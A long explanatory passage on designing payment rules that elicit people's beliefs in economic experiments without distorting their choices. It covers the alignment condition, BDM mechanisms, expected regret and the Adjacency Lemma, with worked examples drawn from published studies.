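To find out whether confidence explained the difference, the researchers then asked participants to guess their rank in their group for each of the first two rounds. Participants were paid for only one of the four tasks, chosen at random, plus $1 for each correct guess.

Pęski and Stewart point out that someone who doesn't expect to win could do badly on purpose, guess that they came last, and collect the bonus. In the first tournament, someone who gives no correct answers is certain to be last or tied for last, and Niederle and Vesterlund accepted any guess that a tie made correct. The plan therefore secures the $1 bonus but gives up any expected winnings, so a person gains from it only if those winnings are less than $1. Expected winnings are $2 per correct answer, multiplied by the chance of winning at that score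 and by the one-in-four chance that the tournament counts. Niederle and Vesterlund estimated the chance of winning at each score by drawing thousands of random groups from their data.

| Correct answers | Chance of winning the tournament | Average cost of failing on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 2% | under $0.10 |
| 11 | at most 5.6% | at most $0.31 |
| 13 | 26.6% | $1.73 |
| 14 | about 48% | about $3.35 |

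People who can solve 13 or more problems would lose more by deliberately failing than the whole bonus is worth. Someone who can solve ten would earn more by failing unless they are already at least 90 percent sure of their rank. Thirty-five of the 80 participants solved eleven or fewer problems, so the bonus could have made failing worthwhile for a large part of the sample.

The first round is much less vulnerable because every correct answer earns money. Each is worth at least 12.5 cents on average from the first task and at least another 12.5 cents from the fourth, which uses the same score. Securing the $1 bonus by giving up ten correct answers therefore costs at least $2.50. Giving up one or two pays only if each answer given up raises the chance of a correct guess by more than 25 percentage points.

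There is no sign that anyone failed on purpose, and the participants had little chance to plan it. Niederle and Vesterlund described each task only just before it began and asked for the guesses at the end, when the scores were already fixed. Someone who failed on purpose would have correctly guessed that they came last in the tournament. Only three of the 80 participants guessed last, and two of them were wrong. Average scores also rose from about 10.4 in the first round to about 12 in the tournament.

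Most participants would have rejected the plan to fail on purpose even if they had known about the bonus in advance, because they were overconfident. Forty-seven of the 80 thought they had come first, which is more than twice the number of groups. The table uses the true chances of winning, but people act on the chances they think they have. To someone who wrongly expects to win with ten correct answers, failing on purpose appears to cost up to $5 instead of less than 10 cents. Better-informed participants could have gained by failing on purpose.

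Niederle and Vesterlund considered hedging, since someone who entered a tournament could guess a low rank as insurance. They thought it unlikely to be a major motive, because people who guessed a high rank were also more likely to enter. That is reassuring about the guesses, but it doesn't address a separate problem, which is that a bonus can reward people for failing even if they don't care about risk.

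### Low stakes for a quadratic forecast

In *Overconfidence in Forecasts of Own Performance*, Clark and Friesen (2009) asked people to forecast their results in two unfamiliar tasks and found that underconfidence was more common than overconfidence. They knew their quadratic rule could reward failure, so they kept the forecast payments small. Their earlier working paper, *Rational Expectations of Own Performance* (2003), explains how they set the amounts.

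The 239 participants were students in New Zealand. One task was to find the highest point of an unknown function by moving around a spreadsheet, and the other was to decode five-letter words. Each task came in sets of ten one-minute rounds. In some sessions, participants won a round by reaching a fixed standard, and in others by finishing among the best five of twelve. Before each set, they forecast how many of the ten rounds they would win.

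Each round won earned 2 points. If P is the forecast and W is the number of rounds won, the forecast earned

5 − (P − W)²/20

points. All the points went towards the chance of winning $30 instead of $8 in a single draw at the end. Because both kinds of points raised the chance of winning the same prize, participants had no reason to use one as insurance for the other, even though both always counted.

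Clark and Friesen worried about two kinds of deliberate failure. A participant might make an honest but pessimistic forecast, then stop trying after winning that many rounds. Or a participant might forecast a low number from the start, planning to lose enough rounds to match it. Under these rules, either plan would reduce the participant's total points, because throwing a round loses 2 points and bringing the result one round closer to the forecast gains at most 0.95. The gain is 0.95 points when the error shrinks from ten rounds to nine, but only 0.05 points when it shrinks from one round to none.

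The four-step check gives the same answer. Someone with a 40 percent chance of winning each round, independently of the others, expects 12.88 points in total: 8 from the rounds and 4.88 from an honest forecast. Forecasting zero and losing every round earns only 5 points. The researchers could have slightly more than doubled the forecast payments before deliberately losing a round was ever worthwhile.

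The researchers also tested whether the forecast payments changed behaviour by running four extra tournament sessions where they asked for forecasts but didn't pay for them. Exactly five people won each round however hard everyone tried, so the number of wins couldn't show a difference. They instead compared effort, using measures such as keys pressed, moves made and time wasted going in the wrong direction, and found no significant differences. In one comparison, the first forecasts were slightly lower when people were paid for accuracy, as they would be if people planned to lose, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and effort wasn't lower as well.

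The forecasts from the sessions with a fixed standard also suggest that not many participants lost rounds on purpose to match pessimistic forecasts. In the second set of the decoding task, participants won on average between 1.2 and 1.7 more rounds than they had forecast. If many had been losing on purpose, they would have stopped closer to the number they had given.

Cheating wasn't profitable in this experiment, so we can't tell from the results whether people would have noticed and used a profitable way to cheat. Forecasts paid at these low stakes were also no more accurate than unpaid ones.

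### Robots that answer quiz questions

Coffman (2014), in *Evidence on Self-Stereotyping and the Contribution of Ideas*, studied why people hold back good answers in a group. Participants answered five-option multiple-choice questions in six categories, such as sports and art. They earned $1.50 per point in the one part of the experiment that counted for payment.

In the main part, participants worked in pairs without talking. For each of 30 questions, each person picked an answer and a place in line from 1 to 4. The answer of the person nearer the front became the pair's answer. If both picked the same place, the computer chose one of their answers at random. Each member gained a point if the pair's answer was correct and lost a quarter of a point if it was wrong.

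Participants later saw the questions again and said how likely their own answers were to be right. Coffman used the BDM mechanism for this and presented the lottery as a robot. The computer would draw one of 100 robots, with accuracies from 1 to 100 percent, and participants set the lowest accuracy at which they would let the robot answer for them. A correct answer earned half a point whether it came from the participant or the robot. Almost all participants (98 percent) correctly answered a test question about the procedure.

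The robot payment doesn't distort the choice of answer, as Pęski and Stewart also note. An answer with a chance q of being right earns about (1 + q²)/4 points on average in the robot part, which increases with q. The expected group payment also increases with q, unless the participant is certain that the partner's answer will be used. The best answer is therefore the one most likely to be right, wherever the participant stands in line.

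Coffman also paid participants 25 cents for correctly guessing whether they had outscored their partner in a category on an earlier individual test. Deliberately failing that test would have made the guess easy, but each correct answer on it was worth $1.50. Even a blind guess among five options was worth 30 cents on average, so if both parts were equally likely to count, throwing away a single answer would have cost more than the whole bonus.

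A quadratic rule with the same half-point prize would have risked rewarding a worse choice in the main part of this experiment. A correct group answer is worth 1.25 points more than a wrong one, but a participant's choice affects that gain only if the group uses their answer. For someone at the back of the line, this happens only if the partner also picks the last place and the computer then chooses that person. With five options, the condition for the quadratic rule fails if people expect the group to use their answer less than 30 percent of the time. Someone at the back is below that limit if the partner picks the last place less than 60 percent of the time.

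Suppose a participant is 35 percent sure of their best answer, knows that another is wrong, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the group will use the answer they pick. Picking the best answer would be worth 0.43 points and picking the wrong one 0.50, leaving out amounts that are the same either way.

This distortion would have affected some groups more than others. Coffman found that women in categories seen as male, and men in categories seen as female, were less willing to put their answers forward than equally able members of the other sex. These people would more often have stood at the back of the line, where a quadratic rule could reward wrong answers. The payment rule might then have lowered their scores, and a researcher could have mistaken the lower scores for a real difference in knowledge.

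## Asking about expected payoff instead of the chance of being right

The BDM mechanism was safe in Coffman's quiz because every correct answer earned the same amount, so the answer most likely to be right also had the highest expected payoff. In many tasks these are different choices, because a forecaster may earn something for coming close, or an investor may lose much more from some mistakes than from others. People can then raise their chance of being exactly right by making a choice that earns less on average. Pęski and Stewart prove that a researcher can always avoid this conflict by asking about the payoff instead of the chance of being right.

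### A game with a prize for coming close

Pęski and Stewart illustrate the problem with a guessing game that gives a smaller reward for a near miss. Suppose a participant guesses a whole number from 1 to 4, earning $10 for an exact hit and $5 for missing by one. The participant gives the numbers 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.40, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25. Guess 3 is worth

0.30 × $10 + (0.05 + 0.25) × $5 = $4.50.

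A guess of 1 is more likely to be exactly right, but its expected payoff is only $4.25 because its one neighbour, 2, is so unlikely. In the game alone, the participant should guess 3.

Now the researcher adds the question "How likely is your guess to be exactly right?" and pays for the answer through the BDM mechanism, with a $10 prize. A coin toss determines whether the game or the forecast is paid. An honest forecaster has a 58 percent chance of the forecast prize after guess 1 and a 54.5 percent chance after guess 3. Guess 1 is therefore worth ½($4.25) + ½($5.80) = $5.025 and guess 3 is worth ½($4.50) + ½($5.45) = $4.975, so adding the belief question has made guess 1 the better choice.

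The table gives the overall value of each guess under this question and under two ways of paying for a forecast of the payoff.

| Guess | Chance of an exact hit | Expected payoff in the game | BDM on "exactly right" | BDM on expected payoff | Quadratic rule on expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | $4.25 | $5.025 | $5.077 | $5.966 |
| 2 | 0.05 | $4.00 | $4.506 | $4.900 | $6.675 |
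| 3 | 0.30 | $4.50 | $4.975 | $5.256 | $6.388 |
| 4 | 0.25 | $4.00 | $4.656 | $4.900 | $6.175 |

Cutting the forecast prize below about $7.14 would make guess 3 best again for this participant, but not for everyone. Someone else may find guesses 1 and 3 almost equally valuable in the game but think 1 is more likely to be exactly right, and then even a tiny forecast prize would make guess 1 the better choice. Pęski and Stewart prove that no payment rule for the "exactly right" question in this game can ensure honest forecasts without giving some participants a reason to change their guess.

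With BDM on expected payoff, guess 3 is still the best guess. Whatever the participant believes, asking about expected payoff this way doesn't change which guess is best, and the same is true of a family of related questions.

### Which questions are aligned

Write u(a;θ) for what choice a pays in the main task when the state is θ, and X(a;θ) for the quantity the belief question is about. The participant reports the expected value of X for the choice they made. The question is incentivizable if some payment rule makes the truth the uniquely best report and leaves the best choices in the main task unchanged. Pęski and Stewart call a question aligned if it has the form

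X(a;θ) = κ(a) + γ(a)[u(a;θ) + d(θ)], with γ(a) not zero.

In the simplest case, κ and d are zero and γ is 1, so X is the payoff. The term d(θ) lets the researcher add any amount that depends on the state but not on the choice. The terms γ and κ change the units and the starting point, and they can differ from choice to choice. They might turn dollars into cents, or an amount won into an amount lost. None of this affects what the researcher learns, because anyone who knows the person's choice can convert the answer back.

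In a quiz with a single prize, dividing the payoff by the prize gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the question "How likely is your answer to be right?" is aligned. In the number game, dividing the payoff by $10 gives 1, ½ or 0, and no choice of κ, γ and d removes the ½ for near misses.

Every aligned question is incentivizable, whatever the main task, as long as the task fits the model. The model has a finite list of choices and states, and the researcher knows the payoffs and eventually sees the state. The person's choice doesn't change the state or their belief about it. Pęski and Stewart (2024), in *Non-distortionary belief elicitation*, a set of slides on the theory, give a short list of examples. Expected payoff and expected regret pass, and so does the probability of a fixed state, while the chance that one's choice turns out to be the best one generally fails. (The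 condition is for a single question. When a researcher asks several, Chen, Wang and Zhang prove in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?* (2026) that a weaker condition on the whole set is enough.)

### Why the payment leaves the choice alone

The proof is a recipe for the payment.

1. The researcher subtracts κ(a) from the question and from the participant's report, and divides both by γ(a). This leaves a question about u(a;θ) + d(θ).
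2. The researcher picks a number L below every value this sum can take and a number M above every value, and rescales the sum to t = (u + d − L)/(M − L), which lies between 0 and 1. The same L and M must serve for every choice.
3. The researcher runs the usual BDM mechanism on the rescaled report, with a ticket that wins the prize with probability t in place of the bet on an event.
4. Let m be the value of t that the participant expects. As with any BDM question, reporting m is best, and an honest participant wins with probability (1 + m²)/2.
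5. This probability rises with m. The expected value of d is the same for every choice, and so are L and M, so m is highest for the choice with the highest expected payoff in the main task.

The game and the forecast both pay most after the same choice, so any mixture of the two does too. This holds for any prize sizes and any odds of the draw, so the researcher can offer a large prize for the forecast without the limit that the quadratic rule needed in the quiz. The forecast payment would reward the right guess even if the game never counted.

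Asking about expected payoff can still distort the choice if the researcher pays with the quadratic rule, the most familiar scoring rule. That rule pays more when the payoff is easy to predict, whether the payoff is high or low. In the table's last column, the best choice is guess 2. It has only a 5 percent chance of being exact, but a 70 percent chance of earning exactly $5, so its payoff is the easiest of the four to forecast.

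Step 1 is easy to neglect when the units differ between choices. Suppose participants guess which of three horses will win, and a correct guess pays $4 for the favourite and $10 for either outsider. A participant who gives the favourite a 60 percent chance and one outsider 30 percent should pick that outsider, which pays $3.00 on average, compared with $2.40 for the favourite. "How likely is your horse to win?" is an aligned question, with γ(a) equal to 1 divided by the prize for that horse. But suppose the researcher runs an ordinary BDM mechanism on the stated chance, with a $10 prize, and tosses a coin to decide whether to pay for the guess or the stated chance. The favourite then becomes the better pick, worth $4.60 overall compared with about $4.23 for the outsider.

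The researcher can fix this by making a ticket on the favourite worth less. When the favourite wins, the ticket should win the forecast prize only 40 percent of the time, and the researcher should multiply the stated chance by 0.4 before comparing it with the random draw. The expected payoff from choosing the favourite then drops to about $3.84, while the payoff from choosing the outsider stays the same. Participants still answer in ordinary probabilities.

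### Questions that don't depend on the choice

If the researcher instead asks everyone how likely the number is to be 3, whatever they guessed, an honest answer earns the same expected reward after every guess. The payment therefore gives no reason to prefer one guess to another. Any proper scoring rule works here, including the quadratic rule.

Pęski and Stewart also count these questions as aligned, although the payoff u no longer appears in them. They are the limit of the formula as d grows and γ shrinks in proportion, which makes u negligible. The proof differs because the belief payment no longer favours the best choice in the main task, so the main task has to be paid with some probability. If only the forecast were ever paid, all four guesses would be equally good.

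The researcher has to ask the same question whatever the guess. If people who guess 3 forecast whether the number is 3, and people who guess 1 forecast whether it is 1, the researcher is again asking each person for the chance that their guess is exactly right.

A fixed question is usually the easiest to use when it would supply the information needed. An experimenter who wants to know what players expect of their partners in a simultaneous game can ask about the partner directly. But the answer to a fixed question often shows little about how confident someone is in their guess. Someone who guessed 1 and gives 3 a 30 percent chance may be fairly sure of their guess or not sure at all.

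### Paying to have a choice replaced

Expected regret is how much less a person expects to earn than the choice that turns out best would have paid. For each state, the regret is

max_b u(b;θ) − u(a;θ),

where the first term is the highest payoff that any choice b could have earned in that state. That term doesn't depend on what the person chose, so the question is aligned, with γ = −1 and d(θ) equal to minus the best payoff. It is therefore incentivizable in every decision problem that fits the model.

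In the number game, the best guess always earns $10, so expected regret is $10 minus the expected payoff and gives the same information. It is $5.50 after guess 3, $5.75 after guess 1 and $6.00 after guess 2 or 4. The two questions differ when the best possible payoff varies with the state. Suppose people choose between a safe $5 and a bet that pays $10 if some event happens. Anyone who takes the safe option expects $5 whatever they believe about the event, so asking for their expected payoff adds no information. Their expected regret is $5 times the probability of the event, which is $2.00 for someone who thinks the event has a 40 percent chance and $0.50 for someone who thinks it has a 10 percent chance.

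Expected regret is also the most a person should pay to have their choice replaced by the best one, if they care only about average earnings. A researcher can therefore elicit it by asking the participant to name a maximum price, then drawing a random price between $0 and $10. If the draw is at or below the maximum, the participant pays the drawn price and receives what the right number would have earned. Otherwise, the participant receives what the original guess earns. This is the original form of the BDM mechanism, which uses a random price instead of a random probability, and naming the true maximum is best for the same reason.

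Participants always have some reason to make a good first guess, even with a chance to buy the right answer, because they keep their original guess whenever the price is too high. For someone who names $5.50, that happens 45 percent of the time. This works only if the prices run as high as the largest possible regret. If they stopped at $5, everyone in the table would want the replacement at any price offered, and their own guess would not affect this part of their pay.

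Hu (2023) used a simpler version in the working paper *Confidence in Inference*. Participants decided whether to pay for a chance to have their action replaced by the optimal one. Pęski and Stewart know of no earlier work that gave people a strict reason to reveal doubt about a decision without distorting the decision. If the price is c and the chance of replacement is λ, a person should pay when their expected regret is above c/λ. If a 10 percent chance is priced at 20 cents, people should pay when their expected regret is above $2. The participant who guessed 3 should pay, because the chance is worth 55 cents to them. Since the replacement might not happen, the first choice still matters even to people who are sure to pay.

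A yes-or-no answer gives much less information than a number, but it may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether people have any doubt. In that case, the cost should be small relative to the chance of replacement.

### How to word the questions

"How much will your guess earn?" is a poor way to ask for an expected payoff. After guess 3, the participant has a 30 percent chance of $10, a 30 percent chance of $5 and a 40 percent chance of nothing. The most likely payoff is $0, so someone could reasonably give that as the answer. The expected payoff of $4.50 isn't a possible result. So the wording has to mention an average or describe a trade.

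| What the researcher wants | Possible wording | Honest answer after guess 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | "If you could play this round many times with the same uncertainty, how much would your guess earn on average?" | $4.50 |
| Expected payoff, as a trade | "What is the lowest chance of winning $10 that you would accept in place of your guess?" | 45 percent |
| Expected regret | "On average, how much less will your guess earn than the right number would have earned?" | $5.50 |
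| Expected regret, as a price | "What is the most you would pay to have your guess replaced by the right number?" | $5.50 |
| Whether regret is above $2 | "Would you pay 20 cents for a 10 percent chance that we replace your guess with the right number?" | Yes |
| A belief unrelated to the choice | "How likely is the number to be 3?" | 30 percent |

The trade in the second row is accurate for everyone only if a near miss also pays in chances, as a 50 percent chance of $10 instead of $5 in cash. Paying this way also keeps the belief question from changing the participant's guess. Alignment refers to what the participant values in the main task, which for a risk-averse person isn't the average amount of money. If a near miss pays $5 in cash, someone with square-root utility should guess 2, the guess most likely to earn something. A forecast payment based on average dollars favours 3, and a forecast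 prize of $25 would change this person's guess. If near misses pay in chances, 3 is the best guess for anyone who prefers winning to not winning, with or without the belief question.

If the question is aligned and the payment is right, a researcher can truthfully tell participants that they will do best by treating the main task as if it stood alone and then answering honestly. Pęski and Stewart expect this instruction to discourage attempts to game the payments. Explaining the full formula may do harm, because Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson report in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that giving people information about the incentives of the binarized scoring rule made their reports less truthful.

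Trades can also reflect motives other than money. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* discusses people who like to bet on themselves. Someone who thinks they have a 60 percent chance of finishing in the top half may prefer that bet to a lottery with a 70 percent chance of the same prize. They would ask for too much in exchange for their guess, and would probably offer too little to have it replaced, so they would look more confident than they are. The proof doesn't cover such people, because it assumes that people care only about their chance of winning the prize.

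### When nobody can see the effort

Outside the laboratory, the researcher often can't observe the choice. *Selective Trials* (Chassang, Padro I Miquel and Snowberg, 2012) considers experiments whose results depend heavily on participants' unseen effort. If a new seed grows badly, the seed may be poor, or the farmers may have expected little from it and neglected it. The paper extends the ordinary randomized trial so that it also reveals what participants think the treatment is worth, for example by measuring their willingness to pay.

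Suppose a farmer thinks that tending the new seed carefully would add $60 to the harvest and take $20 of extra work, while tending it carelessly would add $30 and take no extra work. The best plan is worth $40, so the farmer should bid up to $40 when the researcher draws a random price. Careful tending is still the best plan once the price is settled, because the price doesn't depend on the harvest. If the researcher instead paid the farmer for predicting the harvest, the farmer could work more or less to match the prediction. The researcher would also have to measure the harvest, while the bid requires measuring neither the harvest nor the effort.

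The bid doesn't show why the farmer values the seed at $40. A farmer with less confidence in the seed but more free time might bid the same. But Pęski and Stewart note that willingness to pay is often the only thing a researcher can elicit when some of the choices or results are hidden. It is always incentivizable in their own model.

People seem to manage such bids fairly well. In *Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field*, Burchardi, De Quidt and colleagues tried several variants of the BDM mechanism in rural Uganda, and 86 percent of participants bid optimally when the researchers had fixed the value of the item for sale. *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay* describes a trial of clean-water technology in northern Ghana, where the mechanism gave sensible results despite low literacy and numeracy. The technology's effects also varied with what people were willing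 to pay, in a way that fits the idea that effort matters. But these participants were pricing a product, which is probably easier than pricing the correction of their own mistakes.

### What expected regret measures

The drawback of expected regret is that it mixes the likelihood of a mistake with its size. Consider another participant in the number game who also guesses 3 and thinks it has a 30 percent chance of being exact, but who splits the remaining 70 percent equally between 2 and 4. This participant expects to miss by no more than one, so their expected regret is $3.50 instead of $5.50. A researcher who asked only about regret would call them more confident than the first participant, even though both see the same chance of being exactly right.

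You can't calculate someone's chance of being exactly right from the expected payoff they report. If someone guesses 3 because it is their best choice and reports an expected payoff of $4.50, their chance of being exactly right could be anywhere from 10 to 35 percent.

Whether this matters depends on how the researcher will use the number. In a quiz where every correct answer earns $10, the researcher loses nothing, because an expected regret of $4 means a 60 percent chance of being right. Expected regret is arguably the better measure for predicting whether people will pay for advice or check their work, since a person has little reason to check a choice that is probably wrong, but only by a trivial amount. It can also reveal overconfidence about earnings, as when participants expect their guesses to earn $4.50 on average and the guesses earn $3.80. It is unsuitable for a study of how often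 people think they are right, or for a comparison with earlier results stated as probabilities.

Research on cognitive uncertainty, people's doubt about whether they made the right decision, is a less obvious case. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive uncertainty*, treat it as an easily measured proxy for how noisy people's decisions are. In one of their experiments, participants estimated a probability and then said how likely their estimate was to be within a certain distance of the correct probability. Pęski and Stewart show that a researcher can't reward answers to this question without distortion if the estimate itself earns money under a quadratic rule, and suggest asking about expected regret instead.

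If an estimate a earns 1 − (a − θ)² of a prize when the correct probability is θ, the regret is (a − θ)² of the prize. For someone who reports their average belief, the substitute question therefore asks for expected regret, which as a share of the prize is the variance of that belief, a standard measure of uncertainty. But the amounts of money are small. With a $10 prize, a person who estimates 60 percent and thinks the truth is equally likely to be 50 or 70 has an expected regret of 10 cents. If the possibilities are 40 and 80, it is 40 cents. If the belief question also has a $10 prize and uses a scale from $0 to $10, the truthful answer is still the single best one, but confusing these two amounts costs less than half a cent on average, which hardly anyone would notice.

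The other solution is to keep the question about the chance of being right and change how the main task pays. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) showed 118 students grids of 100 black and white squares, for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. The students estimated the percentage of white squares and could earn $3 if they came within three points. They then stated their confidence by choosing between a bet on their own estimate and lotteries with known odds of winning $3. Because the estimate earned a fixed amount within three points and nothing otherwise, asking how likely they were to be within three points was the same as asking about their expected payoff. Chan and colleagues confirm in an appendix that adding the question doesn't distort the estimate.

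The students handled the procedure well. When a grid was entirely black, and certainty was the obvious answer, 104 of the 118 reported full confidence at both viewing times. The researchers acknowledge that people who dislike unknown odds would still report too little confidence in less obvious cases.

Changing the payment also changes what the estimate means. Because the bonus is fixed, participants do best to report the point whose surrounding range is most likely to contain the truth, rather than the average of what they believe.

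## Testing whether a question can be asked without distortion

Every aligned question is incentivizable, but so are some questions that aren't aligned. If a question isn't aligned, some payment rule might still work for it, and a researcher can't try every rule. Pęski and Stewart found a test that settles many cases without trying any rules, by considering people who are indifferent between two choices.

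### Ties between two choices

In the number game from the previous section, an exact hit earns $10 and a near miss $5. Someone who expects $2 more from guess 3 than from guess 2 won't switch for a forecast payment worth a few cents, but someone who expects the same from both will switch for any amount. So to avoid distorting the choice, two guesses that tie for best in the game must still tie once the forecast payment is added. A rule that breaks the tie in favour of guess 2 will also sway people who very slightly prefer guess 3, so it distorts choices across a range of beliefs.

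Two choices are adjacent if there is a belief under which both are best and no other choice is as good. Guesses 2 and 3 are adjacent because someone who gives the numbers 1 to 4 probabilities of 10, 40, 40 and 10 percent expects $6.50 from either and only $3.00 from guess 1 or 4. But if people estimate a percentage and lose money in proportion to their squared error, estimates of 60 and 70 are not adjacent, because anyone who expects to lose the same amount with either would expect to lose less with 65.

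### Comparing two beliefs

Suppose the researcher asks how likely the guess is to be exactly right. Guesses 2 and 3 are the two best guesses under both of these beliefs.

| | Chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 | Value of guess 2 or 3 in the game | Honest answer after guess 2 | Honest answer after guess 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief P | 10, 40, 40, 10% | $6.50 | 40% | 40% |
| Belief Q | 10, 40, 30, 20% | $6.00 | 40% | 30% |

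The honest answer after guess 2 is the same under both beliefs, while the honest answer after guess 3 changes. That is enough to show that no payment rule can work:

1. Imagine a belief that moves gradually from P to Q. After guess 2, the best report is 40 percent all the way. Because the guess and the report stay the same, the person's expected total reward changes along a straight line.
2. Guesses 2 and 3 tie in the game all the way from P to Q. A rule that doesn't distort the choice must keep them tied, so the best total reward after guess 3 has to follow the same straight line.
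3. After guess 3, the honest report falls from 40 to 30 percent and is 35 percent halfway. Reporting 35 percent at P or Q would be a lie, so it must earn strictly less there than the honest report does. The reward halfway is therefore strictly below the average of the rewards at the two ends.
4. The reward after guess 3 would have to follow a straight line and also sag below it, which is impossible.

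Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster's expected payment is a strictly convex function of the probability, so its curve sags in the middle. A researcher can't remove the sag without also removing the strict reward for honesty.

The same problem arises when a researcher tries to repair the BDM mechanism. After guess 2, an honest forecaster has a 58 percent chance of the forecast prize under both beliefs. After guess 3, the chance is 58 percent under P but 54.5 percent under Q. The researcher can close this gap by adjusting the chance of the prize for people who guess 3, adding 28 percentage points if the number is 4 and deducting 7 points if it is 3. The two guesses then tie at P and at Q. But at the belief halfway between P and Q, guess 3 gives a 57.875 percent chance and guess 2 still gives 58 percent, so the guesses no longer tie. The difference is worth about a cent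 if the prize is $10.

### The Adjacency Lemma

The same argument applies to any adjacent choices a and b. If two beliefs both make a and b the only best choices, and lead to the same honest answer after a, they must also lead to the same honest answer after b. Pęski and Stewart use linear algebra to turn this into a condition on the question itself. There must be numbers ρ, σ and k, with σ not zero, such that in every state θ

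X(b;θ) = σX(a;θ) + ρ[u(b;θ) − u(a;θ)] + k.

X is the quantity the researcher asks about, and u is the main-task payoff, as before. This condition holds exactly when the question is aligned with a and b as the only choices. By the Adjacency Lemma, an incentivizable question is aligned on every pair of adjacent choices.

A quick way to show that a question fails is to find two states in which everything on the right-hand side of the formula is the same but the left-hand side differs. In the number game, guess 3 earns $5 more than guess 2 whether the number is 3 or 4, and guess 2 isn't exactly right in either case. The right-hand side is therefore the same for both numbers. But guess 3 is exactly right only if the number is 3, so the left-hand side differs and the question fails.

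The question passes the test if the reward for near misses is removed. The payoff from guessing 3 minus the payoff from guessing 2 is then $10 if the number is 3, −$10 if it is 2, and zero otherwise. Dividing this difference by $10 and adding X for guess 2 gives X for guess 3 in every state.

A single failing pair rules out a question, but passing on every pair isn't always enough. The other requirements can be seen by drawing a graph with a dot for each choice and a line between adjacent choices. Pęski and Stewart have a complete answer for three kinds of graph.

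### Estimates on a scale

If people estimate a number and lose money in proportion to the squared error, only neighbouring estimates are adjacent, so the graph is a line of dots. A line is a tree (a connected graph without loops). Pęski and Stewart prove that if the graph is a tree, a question is incentivizable exactly when it is aligned on every adjacent pair.

The researcher constructs the payment by joining suitable BDM payments, one for each pair. To make the payments agree on any choice that two pairs share, the researcher rescales each one and adds amounts that depend only on the state. Nobody gains by reporting an estimate far from their true one, because a belief can't move from favouring one side of the shared choice to favouring the other without passing through a point where the shared choice is best.

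This allows some questions that aren't aligned overall. Suppose a company pays an analyst for an accurate forecast of sales on a scale from 0 to 100 and publishes the forecast rounded to the nearest ten. It also asks the analyst for the expected squared error of the published figure. Moving from 63 to 64 doesn't change the published figure, so the alignment formula holds with ρ = 0. Moving from 64 to 65 changes it from 60 to 70, and the formula holds with ρ = −10. No single version of the formula covers the whole scale. Because one works for each neighbouring pair, the company can pay for honest answers to this question without distorting the forecast.

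The question "Is your estimate within x of the truth?" fails even this weaker condition. Enke and Graeber asked 500 people a question of this kind in *Cognitive uncertainty*. Participants saw coloured balls drawn from one of two bags, estimated the probability that the balls came from bag A, and said how certain they were that the best possible estimate was within one percentage point of theirs. The estimate earned them a chance of winning $10, set by the quadratic rule, but the certainty question was unpaid.

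To see why the question fails, take someone torn between estimates of 60 and 61 percent. If they think the best estimate is equally likely to be 60 or 61, they are certain to be within one point either way. If they instead think it has a 25 percent chance of being 59 and a 75 percent chance of being 61, they are still torn, because their average is still 60.5. They are still certain to be within one point if they choose 60, but only 75 percent sure if they choose 61. The change in their beliefs therefore changes the honest answer only if they choose 61.

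Pęski and Stewart prove the failure by counting. The payoff difference between two neighbouring estimates takes a different value for every possible truth, so it takes at least five values on their scale. The question has only two possible outcomes after each estimate, so no combination of the questions for two neighbouring estimates can take more than four values. Their proof uses a slightly simplified version of the experiment, but they report that the original question fails too. The result holds for any strictly proper scoring rule for the estimate, not just the quadratic one.

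The distortion can be large. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the best estimate is 50 and a 40 percent chance that it is 80. Their own best estimate is the average, 62, but that has no chance of being within a point of the truth. If the prize for the estimate is $10, switching to 50 lowers the expected payment for it by 14 cents. If the researcher also offered $10 for the certainty question through the BDM mechanism, switching would raise the expected payment for that question by $1.80. Tossing a coin to decide which of the two questions to pay for would halve both amounts. Anyone who noticed the net gain would move their estimate by 12 percentage points.

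Enke and Graeber had other reasons for not paying. They thought another scoring rule would make the question harder to understand, and that a complicated payment would discourage other researchers from using it. They checked the unpaid answers by giving people the same problem twice. People who reported more uncertainty gave less consistent estimates, with a correlation of 0.30.

For some decisions, a researcher couldn't pay for the answer even if distortion weren't a concern, because there is no way to score it. Enke and Graeber also asked people how much a lottery was worth to them, and how certain they were that its true value to them was within 50 cents of that figure. An experimenter can't observe that true value. The experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had a similar problem. Participants discussed a decision with a chatbot, such as how much money to send to another person,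 and then said how certain they were that their best decision was within 10 cents of the amount they chose. The researchers didn't pay for this answer because most of the decisions depended partly on personal preference. They did pay a 25-cent bonus for guessing what share of the other participants had chosen an amount above a certain threshold, because they could check that guess.

### One answer from several

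In a multiple-choice question with one prize, every pair of answers is adjacent, because someone can give any two of them a 50 percent chance each. A graph with a line between every pair is called complete. Pęski and Stewart prove that only fully aligned questions are incentivizable if three conditions hold:

- Every pair of choices is adjacent.
- There are at least four choices.
- For any four choices, the payoff differences between one of them and the other three are linearly independent. This means that scaling and adding two of the differences never produces the third, even after adding a constant.

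The loops in the graph make the test stricter. If the graph were a line, ρ could be 0 at one step and −10 at the next. In a complete graph, a researcher can apply the lemma from A to B, B to C, and C back to A, and the result has to match the original question for A. With enough overlapping loops, the same alignment formula has to fit every choice.

The number game and an ordinary quiz question with four or more answers both meet all three conditions, so only aligned questions pass in either.

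Adding an option to skip can change the graph. Suppose a correct answer earns $10. If skipping earns $6, no two answers are adjacent, because someone who finds two answers equally likely gives each at most a 50 percent chance and would rather skip. Each answer is adjacent only to skipping, so the graph is a star, which is a tree. If skipping earns $3, every pair is adjacent again. But removing a few lines from the graph doesn't necessarily relax the condition. Another of Pęski and Stewart's examples, put in dollars, might have four answers that pay $5, $5, $10 and $10 and a skip worth $3. The two $5 answers aren't adjacent, yet only aligned questions are incentivizable.

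### Tests with several questions

A test is a single decision in which a person chooses a whole answer sheet. If the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each question, two answer sheets can be adjacent only if they differ on a single question. If two sheets that differ on questions 1 and 2 are both optimal, then both answers to each of those questions are optimal, so sheets that mix those answers are just as good. Pęski and Stewart call a decision with this additive payoff a product problem.

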